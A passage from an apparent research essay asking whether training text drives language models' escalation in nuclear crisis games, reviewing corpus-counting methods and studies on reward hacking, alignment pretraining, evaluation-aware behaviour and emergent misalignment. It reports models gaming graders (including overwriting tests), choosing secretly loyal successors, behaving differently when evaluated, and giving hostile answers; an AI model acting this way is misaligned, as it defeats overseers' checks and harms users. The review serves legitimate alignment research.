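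Their claim that work on restraint is missing is the best supported, if it is limited to restraint during a war between nuclear powers. Much has been written on disarmament, diplomacy and the nuclear taboo, the norm that makes nuclear use unthinkable for most governments, but much less on how to hold back once such a war has begun. In a reading list, CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, notes that wargames have shown little consensus among experts about how deterrence could succeed during a war with China, Russia or North Korea, and calls for more work on the question.

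The shortage of writing on how to lose on tolerable terms could explain why no model ever conceded in Payne's nuclear tournament, although his territory rule could too. The models also differed widely in how readily they escalated, which a surplus of writing on threats doesn't explain.

### How much of a corpus is about strategy?

Writing about strategy almost certainly makes up very little of the training data. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of cleaned web text into 24 topics. It folded less common subjects into larger ones, so mathematics became part of science and technology. The list includes politics, history and fashion, but not strategy as a separate topic.

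Suppose strategists have written a thousand important books of 100,000 words each, or about 130 million tokens. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), an open collection of web text, contains 24 trillion tokens, about 180,000 times as many. Reviews, lectures and quotations would add to the strategists' share, but it would still be tiny.

The books still matter, because how often a text appears in a corpus is different from how much it influences a decision. If a prompt describes two nuclear powers in a standoff, passages about nuclear standoffs will affect the prediction far more than recipes will, however many recipes there are. The balance between escalation and restraint matters most within the small set of passages that resemble the prompt.

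Developers also don't give all text equal weight. Many use quality filters, programs that score documents and keep the highest-scoring ones, and Wettig and colleagues found that these filters change the mixture of topics as a side effect. They also searched for the mixture that would most improve results on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. The mixture they found contained far more science and technology than the original corpus, and more history, health and academic writing. Their method capped each category at 6.5 times its original share. A developer who uses a similar method may give academic books on strategy several times the weight that their raw frequency suggests.

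Deterrence theory resembles a crisis briefing, but so do thrillers, news reports, alternate histories and forum posts about strategy games. Schneider's point about non-events may apply even more strongly to these other genres than to scholarship, since a crisis that ends peacefully makes a poor plot and a short news story. The corpus could therefore lean towards escalation even if strategists' own writing were balanced. In that case, writing more about restraint, as Panda and Reddie propose, would help only if there were enough of it to outweigh this other material.

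### The same explanation for opposite findings

CSIS suggests that the models in its study lean towards cooperation because historical training data often discuss Western-led international institutions. But it also blames training data for the models' readiness to recommend that some countries escalate.

Jensen, Atalan and Reynolds (2024), who are affiliated with CSIS, write in *Large Language Models Are What We Make of Them* that if a model escalates in a crisis scenario, its data inputs must have been more escalatory than expected or desired. They also observe that models often give "quite pacifist" answers to security questions, but attribute this to guardrails, the restrictions that developers add to prevent harmful output. They therefore treat escalation, but not pacifism, as evidence about the data.

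The trouble with this can be put in terms of probability. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that training text causes a model's behaviour in crises, and let $E$ be what researchers observe. Then

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}$$

The observation supports $H$ only if it is more likely when $H$ is true than when $H$ is false, which means the middle fraction must be greater than 1. But nobody has said what the training text contains, so $H$ doesn't make escalation any more likely than cooperation. Researchers would have offered $H$ as the explanation for either result, so finding escalation doesn't support it.

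A reasonable defence is that text about trade and treaties might lean towards cooperation while text about military crises leans towards escalation, and a model could have picked up both. This would fit the CSIS results fairly well, but it would be much more convincing if someone had first measured how each kind of text leans and then predicted the models' answers from that.

Training text alone also can't explain some differences between models. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven models for *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, the technical paper behind the CSIS study. They found that Llama 3.1 8B was among the three most escalatory, but the larger Llama 3.1 70B wasn't. The two belong to the same model generation and presumably share most of their pretraining text. A lean in that text may still push both models in the same direction, but something else,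 perhaps size or fine-tuning, has to account for the gap between them.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, challenge Panda and Reddie and suggest that the objectives of the game cause the escalation. They don't claim to have shown this, and the first study they propose is to find the origin of the bias.

### Has anyone counted?

No one appears to have published a count of escalatory and de-escalatory reasoning in an open corpus. The closest work, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025), concerns domestic politics. It sampled documents from the training data of three open models and used other language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Of the roughly 474,000 documents classified from Dolma 3, the main pretraining corpus of the OLMo 3 model, about 3.8% leaned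 left, 2.2% leaned right, and the rest were neutral or had no political content.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models. For each of eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, they counted supporting documents $S$ and opposing documents $O$ and calculated

$$\frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

which runs from −1 when every document with a view opposes the policy to +1 when every one supports it. They asked the models about the same issues and found a correlation of 0.88 between the positions in the data and the models' answers. Most of the base models already showed the pattern.

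This strong correlation makes it more believable that a model's views follow its corpus. But if the correlation rests on eight points, one for each issue, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.46 to 0.98. The pretraining corpora also contained very similar positions, so the study can show that models favour policies that are popular in text, but not that a model trained on different text would have favoured different policies. Answering a question about childcare is also very different from choosing a move in a crisis.

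### How to search a trillion words

Reading a whole corpus for every query would be too slow, so search tools build an index first. The simplest kind, like the index of a book, lists the documents that contain each word. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) uses Elasticsearch, a search engine of this kind. Building the index for a huge corpus can take days, but much of the other analysis is cheap. Several standard measurements of C4, a large collection of web text, cost between twenty cents and about $35 in computing time.

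*Infini-gram* (2024) counts word sequences of any length in a corpus of a trillion tokens. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. All occurrences of "backed down under pressure" are therefore next to one another in the list, and the program only has to find the first and the last. It finds each by repeatedly halving the search range, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion entries, and the distance between them gives the count.

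Both tools find only exact matches, so a search for "backed down" misses "gave way". *SoftMatcha* (2025) also accepts near matches. It represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words with similar meanings. It works on billions of words, but not trillions.

None of these tools can identify what a text argues. "Back down" appears both in advice to back down and in advice never to do so. Counting the word "escalation" would be even more misleading, because people who warn against escalation probably use the word more than anyone else, and a library of peace research would appear to favour it. Search can find relevant passages, but someone still has to read them.

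### Making the count

Library-style subject codes could narrow the search. The documents in *Essential-Web v1.0* carry codes compatible with the Dewey Decimal system, and *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026), which uses similar codes, assigns 355 to 359 to military science. But subject codes can mislead. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), a corpus of 242 billion tokens from Harvard Library's collections, maps artillery, military engineering, and infantry drill and tactics to military science, but international relations to political science. A search limited to military science would therefore find many texts on gunnery and probably miss Schelling's work.

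Sampling has to allow for how rare the subject is. Ceron and colleagues used reservoir sampling, which goes through a corpus once and gives every document the same chance of selection. That worked for politics, but if only one document in 10,000 describes a choice between standing firm and giving way, a random sample of 500,000 would contain about 50. The estimated share favouring firmness would then have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and reducing that to three points would take nearly 11 million documents. A more practical method would be to use subject codes and soft search to divide the corpus into likely and unlikely parts, sample the likely parts heavily, and weight the results by the size of each part. News, scholarship, fiction and games should have separate totals, since the dispute is partly about which of them matters. Each language should also have its own total,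 because state-controlled media shape the text available in some of them.

Defining the categories is the hardest part. Douglass and colleagues provide a starting point, a list of crisis behaviours that happens to contain 38 escalatory or uncooperative ones and 38 de-escalatory or cooperative ones. But it classes joining a war on another state's behalf as cooperative, which is true for the ally but not for the enemy. More importantly, a list of moves omits the lessons readers would draw from them. Accounts of July 1914 are full of escalation and usually serve as a warning against it. Accounts of the 1938 Munich agreement, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, usually serve as a warning against concessions.

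Coders would therefore have to record the move, its outcome, and whether the author approves. For the assumption that a concession invites the next demand, they would count the passages in which conceding leads to further demands ($F$) and those in which it settles the matter ($G$). The lean would be $(F-G)/(F+G)$, the same calculation that Ceron and colleagues used for policy issues. Every pair of opposing assumptions needs its own figure, because an overall escalation score could hide that a corpus is balanced on nuclear use but lopsided on concessions.

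At least two people should code the same passages without seeing each other's answers. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of passages on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Ceron and colleagues' two annotators averaged about 0.65, but managed only 0.54 on whether a document favoured an open foreign policy. Crisis texts are harder still. *ICBeLLM* (2024), which describes the automated coding of crisis histories, reports that expert coders agreed with one another about 65% of the time and novices only about 30%. Those are plain percentages, with no correction for chance. A corpus count would need experts and very clear instructions, and a small lean might disappear into their disagreements.

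People can code a few thousand passages, and a language model would have to classify the rest. Its errors matter most if they are more common for one kind of passage than another. In a test on news articles, the classifier that Ceron and colleagues used correctly identified 75% of right-leaning documents but only 59% of left-leaning ones, so it would tend to make a balanced corpus look as if it leaned right. They found a lean to the left anyway, so the true lean may be larger. A classifier for strategic reasoning needs the same check. If language models have learned to assume that concessions fail, the classifier may also label passages as supporting that assumption when human coders would not.

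Finally, the researcher would have to multiply each total by the number of times the developer used that text in training. Open projects publish enough information to do this at least roughly. The resulting figures would describe the text in the proportions used in training, and the researcher could use them to record a prediction about the model's moves before anyone ran a crisis simulation. The simulation could then show that the prediction was wrong. Showing that the text caused those moves would still require training models on deliberately altered corpora.

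## How descriptions of behaviour become behaviour

Several groups of researchers have trained models on altered text and measured what changed. The text they added was about AI systems and animals rather than war, but their experiments bear on the second premise, that training turns assumptions into dispositions. They also cover the harder case, in which the training text describes conduct without demonstrating it. It isn't obvious why training on a history of the Cuban Missile Crisis should affect a model's advice, since such a history contains no example of a language model advising a president.

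### Knowing a doctrine and following it

A model that can explain each rung of Herman Kahn's escalation ladder may still advise Orvia's president to open talks, as a pacifist historian could. A model can learn a doctrine without acquiring a disposition to follow it, because different pretraining documents call for different predictions. The model needs Kahn's arguments to predict the next sentence of a chapter on him. Those arguments are little help in predicting a memorandum by an adviser who thinks Kahn was dangerous, because the model has to estimate what that adviser would recommend.

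Training a model on more text about coercion should make it better at explaining coercion. The training will make the model more coercive only if it also changes the model's predictions of how the character it is playing will act.

### From characters to conduct

The persona account is based on the idea that a model plays a character, called a persona, when it answers. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out the current form of the account in *The Persona Selection Model*. All three work at Anthropic, and they credit earlier writers with the general idea.

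The account starts with a base model learning to predict text, much of which is about people. Predicting what a person will say or do next requires some model of that person. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, the base model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. By the end of pretraining, it can produce the lines of many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems.

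Fine-tuning then makes one of these characters, the assistant, the default. The developer trains the model on conversations in which the assistant is helpful and knowledgeable, which favours characters who would talk like that. There is some evidence for this in the models' internal activity. Marks and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues (2025) found a pattern that separates the assistant from other characters, with helpful, professional human types at the assistant's end of the scale. The same pattern existed in the base models, so fine-tuning didn't create it from nothing.

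If a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its character, a statement about that character should change the behaviour, even without examples to copy. Berglund and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Taken out of context*. As Marks and colleagues describe the experiment, the researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When prompted to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though its training had included no demonstrations of Pangolin doing so. This is called out-of-context reasoning, because the model uses information from its training documents that is missing from the prompt.

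Hua and colleagues (2025) later found a similar effect with a less artificial habit. They trained a model called Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it adds certain labels to its Python code only when someone is evaluating it. The model then added those labels when it was told, or could infer, that it was under evaluation.

The account can be written as a sum over characters. Let $c$ stand for a character, $s$ for the situation and $m$ for a move:

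$$p(m\mid s)=\sum_{c}p(c\mid s)\,p(m\mid c,s)$$

The first factor is the weight the model gives to each character in this situation, and the second is how likely that character is to make the move. Suppose the model can play only two advisers in the Orvia standoff, a hawk who rejects withdrawal 90% of the time and a cautious diplomat who rejects it 20% of the time. With equal weights, the model rejects withdrawal in 55% of its answers. If fine-tuning shifts the weights to 10% hawk and 90% diplomat, the figure falls to 27%, even though what the model learned about hawks has not changed. Training text could also change the second factor, for example by making even the diplomat expect concessions to fail.

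This account is a simplification. Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't quite support a strict version, in which fine-tuning only reweights characters the model already has. They are also unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour its persona explains. Extensive later training might produce goals that don't belong to any character.

### The same subject with opposite claims

A tendency to cheat is closer to the dispositions at issue in crisis games than an arbitrary habit like using German. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by exploiting the way it is graded, for instance by rewriting a test so that it always passes. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary study from 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues generated two sets of documents, one in which Anthropic's model Claude never reward hacks and one in which it always does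 when given the chance. The documents discuss reward hacking in general terms and don't show anyone hacking a task.

The researchers continued training several base models on documents about either a cheating Claude or an honest one, then gave them tasks that encouraged cutting corners, such as writing a glowing review of a phone from its specifications. In the most capable model of the series, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the first set of documents and fell to 3.5% after the second. In Haiku, a separate model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. Two other models didn't follow this pattern. One didn't cheat more after the first set, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The other didn't cheat less after the second set, but it often strayed from the task anyway.

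Both sets used terms connected with reward hacking about equally often, but they mostly shifted behaviour in opposite directions. Both should have increased familiarity with the subject, so this difference supports the distinction between knowledge and disposition.

The models also wrote out their reasoning before they answered, and that reasoning didn't always change in the same direction as their behaviour. In the most capable model, reasoning aimed at maximizing reward rose from 0.5% of responses to 7.3% after the documents about a cheating Claude. It also rose to 2.2% after the documents about an honest Claude, even though actual cheating went down. Hu and colleagues believe this happened because some of the honest-Claude documents presented obedience to the user as the best way to earn reward. A crisis transcript can mislead a reader in the same way. A model that writes about credibility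 and resolve has picked up the vocabulary of deterrence, but it may still be less likely to escalate than a model that mentions neither.

The effects shrank under realistic fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues tried several methods on Haiku, and all of them removed the most harmful changes, including attempts to overwrite the tests in programming tasks. These attempts had already been rare, at 0.09% of cases in the model trained on cheating documents. Some methods left small differences in ordinary reward hacking.

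Another experiment suggests that later training can hide an effect without removing it. The researchers fine-tuned models to be helpful, after which the models rarely reasoned about reward, and then trained them on tasks that rewarded cheating as well as honest work. All the models cheated more, but those that had trained on the documents about cheating reasoned about reward far more often than the others. If strategy works similarly, a model could seem restrained after fine-tuning and still learn to escalate more readily in a later round of training.

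### Seven billion parameters and a changed corpus

Hu and colleagues concentrated their documents at the end of training, where they would have the most influence, and warn that this makes the setting artificial. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, instead changed the training text from the start, altering only the text about AI systems. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and cost about $35,000 each to train.

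The researchers first trained each model on 500 billion tokens of general web text. Next came midtraining, a shorter stage with 50 billion tokens of higher-quality and longer documents, plus some multiple-choice questions to teach the model the test format. One model received this text unaltered. For another, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with hostile portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings. The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents. Two further models received the unaltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations.

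In the test, the model plays an AI that must choose between two actions. For example, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The second action is misaligned, meaning it goes against what the developers intend, but it would help an AI with almost any hidden goal. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 such questions from articles, interviews and textbook chapters on AI safety. The researchers asked each question in eight ways, using four layouts, each with the answers in both orders.

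For each question based on an article, researchers generated roughly 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar choice and behaves well, and about as many in which it behaves badly. They generated none for the 1,503 questions based on textbooks, so the answers to those questions show whether the documents' effect extends to new situations.

The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. "Throughout" means the synthetic documents appeared in both pretraining and midtraining, and "at the end" means they appeared only in an extra stage afterwards.

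| Training text | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After fine-tuning, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 |
| Badly behaved AI added throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 |
| Badly behaved AI added at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 |
| Well-behaved AI added at the end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 |

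Training on documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45% to 9%. The rate fell similarly on the textbook questions, so the model hadn't simply memorized what an AI does in each scenario. Removing discussion of AI, including its bad conduct, helped less than adding these documents.

The starting figure of 45% needs some care. Someone who picks between two answers at random gets 50%, so a model can score 45% because it has bad tendencies or because it often ignores what the answers say. If it ignores the content of the answers in a share $g$ of cases, and otherwise chooses the misaligned one at a rate $r$, its expected score is

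$$\frac{g}{2}+(1-g)\,r$$

A score of 45% could mean that half of the model's answers are guesses and $r$ is 40%, or that 80% are guesses and $r$ is only 25%. The model trained on unaltered text also had the strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position. Part of the fall to 9% may therefore have occurred because the model that scored 9% had learned to tell the two kinds of action apart. But the 73.5% in the fourth row is too far above one half to be explained by guessing, so descriptions of bad conduct did make that model choose worse.

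### What later training left

Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models in the same way, using about two million conversations followed by pairs of better and worse answers. The gap between the model trained on unaltered text and the one trained on text featuring well-behaved AI throughout narrowed from about 35 points to 22. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, their rates were 33.5% and 9.3% respectively.

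After fine-tuning, the model trained throughout on documents about badly behaved AI made misaligned choices 26.9% of the time, less often than the model trained without those documents. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. But adding the same kind of document at the end of training left a model worse off even after fine-tuning, and they have no clear explanation for the difference. So even a perfect count showing that the corpus favours escalation wouldn't guarantee that the finished model does too.

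About 500 million synthetic tokens at the end of training changed the base models more than 5.5 billion spread throughout it. A developer who adds scholarly books late in training might therefore give strategists much more influence than their share of the whole corpus suggests.

It is uncertain whether effects like these would survive the heavier fine-tuning of a commercial model. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and most of the safety examples in their fine-tuning dealt with misuse by people, not with an AI deceiving its developers. OLMo 3, an open model of similar size that they tested for comparison, was not trained on their documents and chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, close to the result for their own fine-tuned models whose training text depicted well-behaved AI. They could afford only one training run per condition,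 so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. Their questions also test only which action a model picks in a single answer, whereas a crisis game goes on for many turns against an opponent who reacts.

Tice and colleagues also tested stories by having AI companions written into public-domain novels. In one, Huckleberry Finn travels with a cheerful and steadfast AI. The stories reduced misaligned choices far less than the team's documents about specific scenarios did. This may be partly because much of a story is plot and scenery, but the stories' situations were also less like the test, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of fiction. Anthropic has nonetheless used stories, together with documents about its model's constitution, to train against blackmail. If fiction is generally a weak influence, the thrillers and alternate histories in a corpus may matter less than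 their number suggests.

### Documents about kindness to animals

The treatment of animals is a more ordinary subject than an AI's plans for its successor, and developers rarely train for it, so the effect of added training is easier to see. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained the small open model Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 synthetic documents, such as policy memos and research abstracts. The documents contain no instructions to care about animals, but they describe AI systems that naturally develop empathy for non-human beings after being trained to be helpful, harmless and honest, and projects that get better results when they consider animal welfare.

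The test has 26 questions that call for practical advice, such as how a city should relocate a colony of foxes. Another language model grades each answer on criteria such as whether it considers the animals' interests. The model trained on documents scored 77%. A model trained on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers scored 40%, even though those examples demonstrated the desired behaviour directly.

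That doesn't show that description works better than demonstration. Documents are longer than answers, so the first model trained on about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the second (5.12 million against 0.19 million). Each further round of ordinary, unrelated question-and-answer training also narrowed the gap. The scores were 47.9% and 41.7% after 2,500 examples, and 52.2% and 51.7% after 5,000.

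The documents may still have had a lasting effect, because both models in that comparison had trained on material in favour of animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also used a control model trained on documents about dense city building. After 5,000 unrelated examples, the model trained on the animal documents still scored higher than the control, 55.7% to 44.8%, although the documents' advantage over direct examples had disappeared.

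Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that later training weakened the effect of their documents more than it did for Tice and colleagues. They suggest that the order of training explains this, since they added the documents to a model that had already been fine-tuned. But fine-tuning on ordinary conversations also greatly reduced compassion in another of their experiments, which began with a base model, so the order can't be the whole explanation. The amount of text could also have contributed, since Tice and colleagues used up to a thousand times as many synthetic tokens.

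Of these studies, the experiment that began with a base model also comes closest to testing the effect of text about states. One version of its documents associated AI assistants with kindness, while the other praised institutions that cared about animal welfare and didn't mention AI. The version about AI made the model noticeably kinder to animals. Books about strategy are more like the version without AI, because they describe what governments and generals do.

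### States are not AI systems

The documents in these experiments in effect described the models themselves. Tice and colleagues also began their questions to the base models by stating that the model was an AI. By contrast, a passage about Nikita Khrushchev withdrawing Soviet missiles from Cuba describes Khrushchev. If a text's influence depends on whether the character it describes matches the one the model plays, thousands of such passages could leave an AI adviser's recommendations unchanged.

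The match may not have to be so close. Marks and colleagues argue that the assistant is made partly from human characters. Claude has explained the human craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors", and a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. These errors are easier to explain if the character is drawn largely from text about people rather than only from text about AI. An assistant asked for military advice might therefore draw on the advisers and officials in its training text. In many crisis games, the model doesn't play an assistant at all. Payne's models played the leaders of nuclear states, and accounts of real leaders describe the sort of character the prompt called for.

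But a model may keep the assistant's dispositions when it plays another character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin. Heads meant the user would ask for a harmless sum about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. Claude continued the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many such pairs of tasks, the base model typically gave both sides about equal odds. The preferences that the assistant acquired in fine-tuning affected text that the user was supposed to be writing.

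In the wargame by Lamparth and colleagues, the choices of the pacifist and sociopath teams didn't differ significantly, which fits this too. That result comes from older models, but it counts against the idea that a model told to be a president simply acts as the presidents in its training data did.

Strategic assumptions could also affect a decision independently of character. "A concession invites the next demand" is a claim about what happens after a concession, and it applies whether the adviser is a general, a diplomat or a computer program. If training text has made a model predict a second demand after every withdrawal, the model will advise Orvia against withdrawing, even if it doesn't resemble any historical figure. In the earlier formula, this changes how likely each character is to make the move, but not the weights on the characters.

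The experiments offer some support for this, but none isolates it. Hu and colleagues' documents contained both statements about Claude's character and general claims about what works, such as that reward hacking is the most efficient way to maximize reward. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents likewise included the claim that kindness to animals produces better results. In both studies, the models changed after training on both kinds of claim together. The comparison between documents with and without AI suggests that statements about the assistant's character had an effect of their own, but it doesn't measure how much the claims about results contributed.

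Brazilek and Tidmarsh also found that training documents can affect a model's behaviour beyond their subject. Humans never appeared in their animal documents, yet the model became more compassionate towards people than the control trained on city planning, and the difference survived later fine-tuning. The evidence is thin, because the test of compassion towards people had only fifteen questions and both models often gave incoherent answers. Tice and colleagues found much less spread beyond the subject of their documents. Training on documents about well-behaved AI barely changed the models' scores on the five standard personality traits, such as agreeableness. A model trained on accounts of superpower rivalry therefore may not become tougher in every negotiation.

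A bigger obstacle to applying this result to strategy is that all of these documents were one-sided. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, a single scenario came with thousands of documents in which the AI made the same choice. Writing about strategy contains arguments on both sides, and a model that has learned both could also have learned when each applies, so that its advice would depend on the facts, as it should. One-sided training can show that text can create a disposition, but not how large an imbalance in a disputed subject has to be before the model takes a side.

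It is also unclear how much text would be enough. One per cent of a corpus of 24 trillion tokens is 240 billion, more than 1,800 times the size of the imaginary library of a thousand strategy books in the previous section. If the effect depends on the text's share of the corpus, the strategists' books make up far too small a share for these results to apply to them. But five million tokens changed the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B when they came late in training. Tice and colleagues list as an open question whether a fixed amount of text is enough to influence a model, however large the rest of the corpus is.

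Training text might also lead a model to escalate without giving it a strategic assumption. Marks and colleagues consider the possibility that a model continues a whole story in which the assistant is only one character, and that the story leads to outcomes the character never intended. In fiction, a crisis usually gets worse before it ends, so a model could escalate because that is what comes next in such a plot. GPT-5.2 is a partial counterexample, since it stayed restrained through Payne's open-ended games while its opponents escalated. If other models do follow the plot, their stated reasons would not reliably explain why they escalated, and documents arguing that concessions can work might not change their moves.

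Books about states seem most likely to influence a model through its beliefs about consequences, because this doesn't require the model to treat a description of a head of government as a description of itself. If the books instead shape the model's character, histories of national leaders should affect it more when it plays Orvia's president than when it advises the president as an AI. The change of role should make little difference if the influence comes from a belief that concessions fail.

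## What fine-tuning adds: examples, rewards and trained restraint

Fine-tuning works on the model's own answers, so it could create a strategic assumption even if books about what presidents and generals did had no effect on the model's advice. But few fine-tuning examples are likely to resemble a nuclear crisis, so whether fine-tuning matters in one depends on how far the model generalizes from other kinds of tasks.

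### Training on bets

A preference for risk is probably the closest researchers have come to training a strategic assumption into a model with examples. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on choices between a safe option and a risky one, without labelling which was risky. Models trained on the risky choices then described themselves as risk-seeking, so they had learned a general tendency from particular cases. A model might learn "never give way" in the same way from a few thousand examples of rejected demands.

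Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a small model, Gemma 2 9B, in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They asked it, for example, whether it preferred risk or safety, and judged all its answers to be accurate descriptions of its training. The result held even when they trained only a very small adapter, a set of extra numbers added to one layer while the model's original parameters stayed fixed.

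In another rerun, described in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined what such an adapter does. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and the adapter added nearly the same list every time. In a model trained on safe choices, the words most closely associated with that list included "cautious" and "lowering". The added list lay along almost the same line whether the model was reading a training question or a description of the Battle of Trafalgar. The training had apparently taught the model a general push towards caution, present even when there was no bet to consider. The researchers didn't ask the model for advice on naval battles, so we don't know whether the push would have changed that advice.

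A model that calls itself risk-seeking may still be careful about anything other than money. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, trained models on lottery choices that followed a formula for the value of winning an amount $x$. In its standard form, the formula is

$$u(x)=\frac{x^{1-\theta}}{1-\theta}$$

The most reckless setting was $\theta=-5$, which makes a prize's value grow with the sixth power of its amount. Someone with this preference would rather have a 2% chance of 200 dollars than a guaranteed 100 dollars. After training on pairs of better and worse choices, the models matched this preference on about 94% to 98% of new lotteries. Showing a model up to 40 example choices in the prompt, without training, didn't work.

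The researchers then gave several trained versions a questionnaire about financial, health, recreational, ethical and social risks. The reckless setting clearly raised financial risk-taking, but risk-taking in the other four areas changed much less. If strategic assumptions behave like this, training a model to bargain hard over prices may have little effect on its advice about troops.

Training on a description of a character may carry further. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wanted models that are cautious with money and other resources, but only to a set degree. They used the formula

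$$u(x)=-e^{-0.01x}$$

under which a coin toss for 100 dollars is worth about 38 dollars instead of 50. One copy of the model had a description of this character in its prompt. A second copy, without the description, answered open-ended questions about matters such as personal finance and charitable grants, and training pulled its word probabilities towards those of the first copy. The Gemma models became almost as cautious as the copies that could read the description, while the Qwen models changed much less. In Gemma, the caution carried over strongly to choices about computing time but more weakly to choices about saving lives, which are closer to what a crisis game involves.

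Dhoot and colleagues also changed the form of the questions, which is one way to check for a disposition. When they removed the list of options and asked for a free division of a budget, models trained on worked answers often replied in the format of their training and put the whole budget on the gamble, so their caution had depended on the question looking familiar. By contrast, the larger Gemma model trained on the character description answered without calculating and was too cautious on every question near the break-even point, which looks a lot like recitation. All four models also came to favour immediate rewards more strongly, which the researchers hadn't intended.

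### Insecure code and unrelated answers

Fine-tuning on a narrow task sometimes changes a model's behavior on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write computer code with security flaws. Some of the models, GPT-4o in particular, then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, and even said they were willing to harm people. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that this effect, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment, did not appear when they trained models on secure code or on insecure code with an educational purpose.

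The best-known figure, 20%, overstates how common the effect was. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that it came from eight questions the original researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 unfinished sentences and compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. One sentence was about what the model would do if someone betrayed its trust. One model wrote about ending the friendship when trained on secure code and about an armed threat when trained on insecure code. GPT-4o again became more misaligned on every test. But of twelve open models, only two did so in both training runs, and both were very large (235 billion and 671 billion parameters). Three others did so in one of the two runs.

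The hostile answers also appeared late in training, usually well after the models had learned to write insecure code. Stopping before they appeared kept 93% of that skill on average. A developer could often avoid them by testing the model on subjects other than code during training.

Later work makes the phenomenon look even more fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but this effect depended largely on response lengths in the training data. After equalizing the lengths, the researchers could shift the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models. The two most recent were the least susceptible, although newer models weren't consistently better across the group.

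For crisis decisions, the most useful result concerns distance. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how similar each test question was to the training data, using the model's internal representations before the harmful training. If $a$ is the list of numbers for a question and $\bar a$ is the average for the training questions, the distance is

$$d=1-\cos(a,\bar a)$$

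Answers tended to be less harmful the further the question was from the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. The same content also produced on average 52.5% less misalignment when the researchers presented it as code instead of as advice.

Li and colleagues use the first finding to argue against the persona account. If fine-tuning simply replaced the helpful assistant with a villain, the model should behave just as badly on distant subjects. The fine-tuned models behaved less badly as subjects became more distant, while models prompted to play an evil character did not. This rules out a complete replacement, but the persona account also allows a model to weight its characters differently in different situations.

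Code with security flaws contains no view about concessions or first strikes. If fine-tuning on such code made a model more violent in a crisis game, the training would have caused the escalation without giving the model any belief about how conflict works. Testing how the model responds to a friend who has let it down could separate general hostility from a belief that concessions fail, because only general hostility should carry over to that situation.

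### Rewards and the reason for an act

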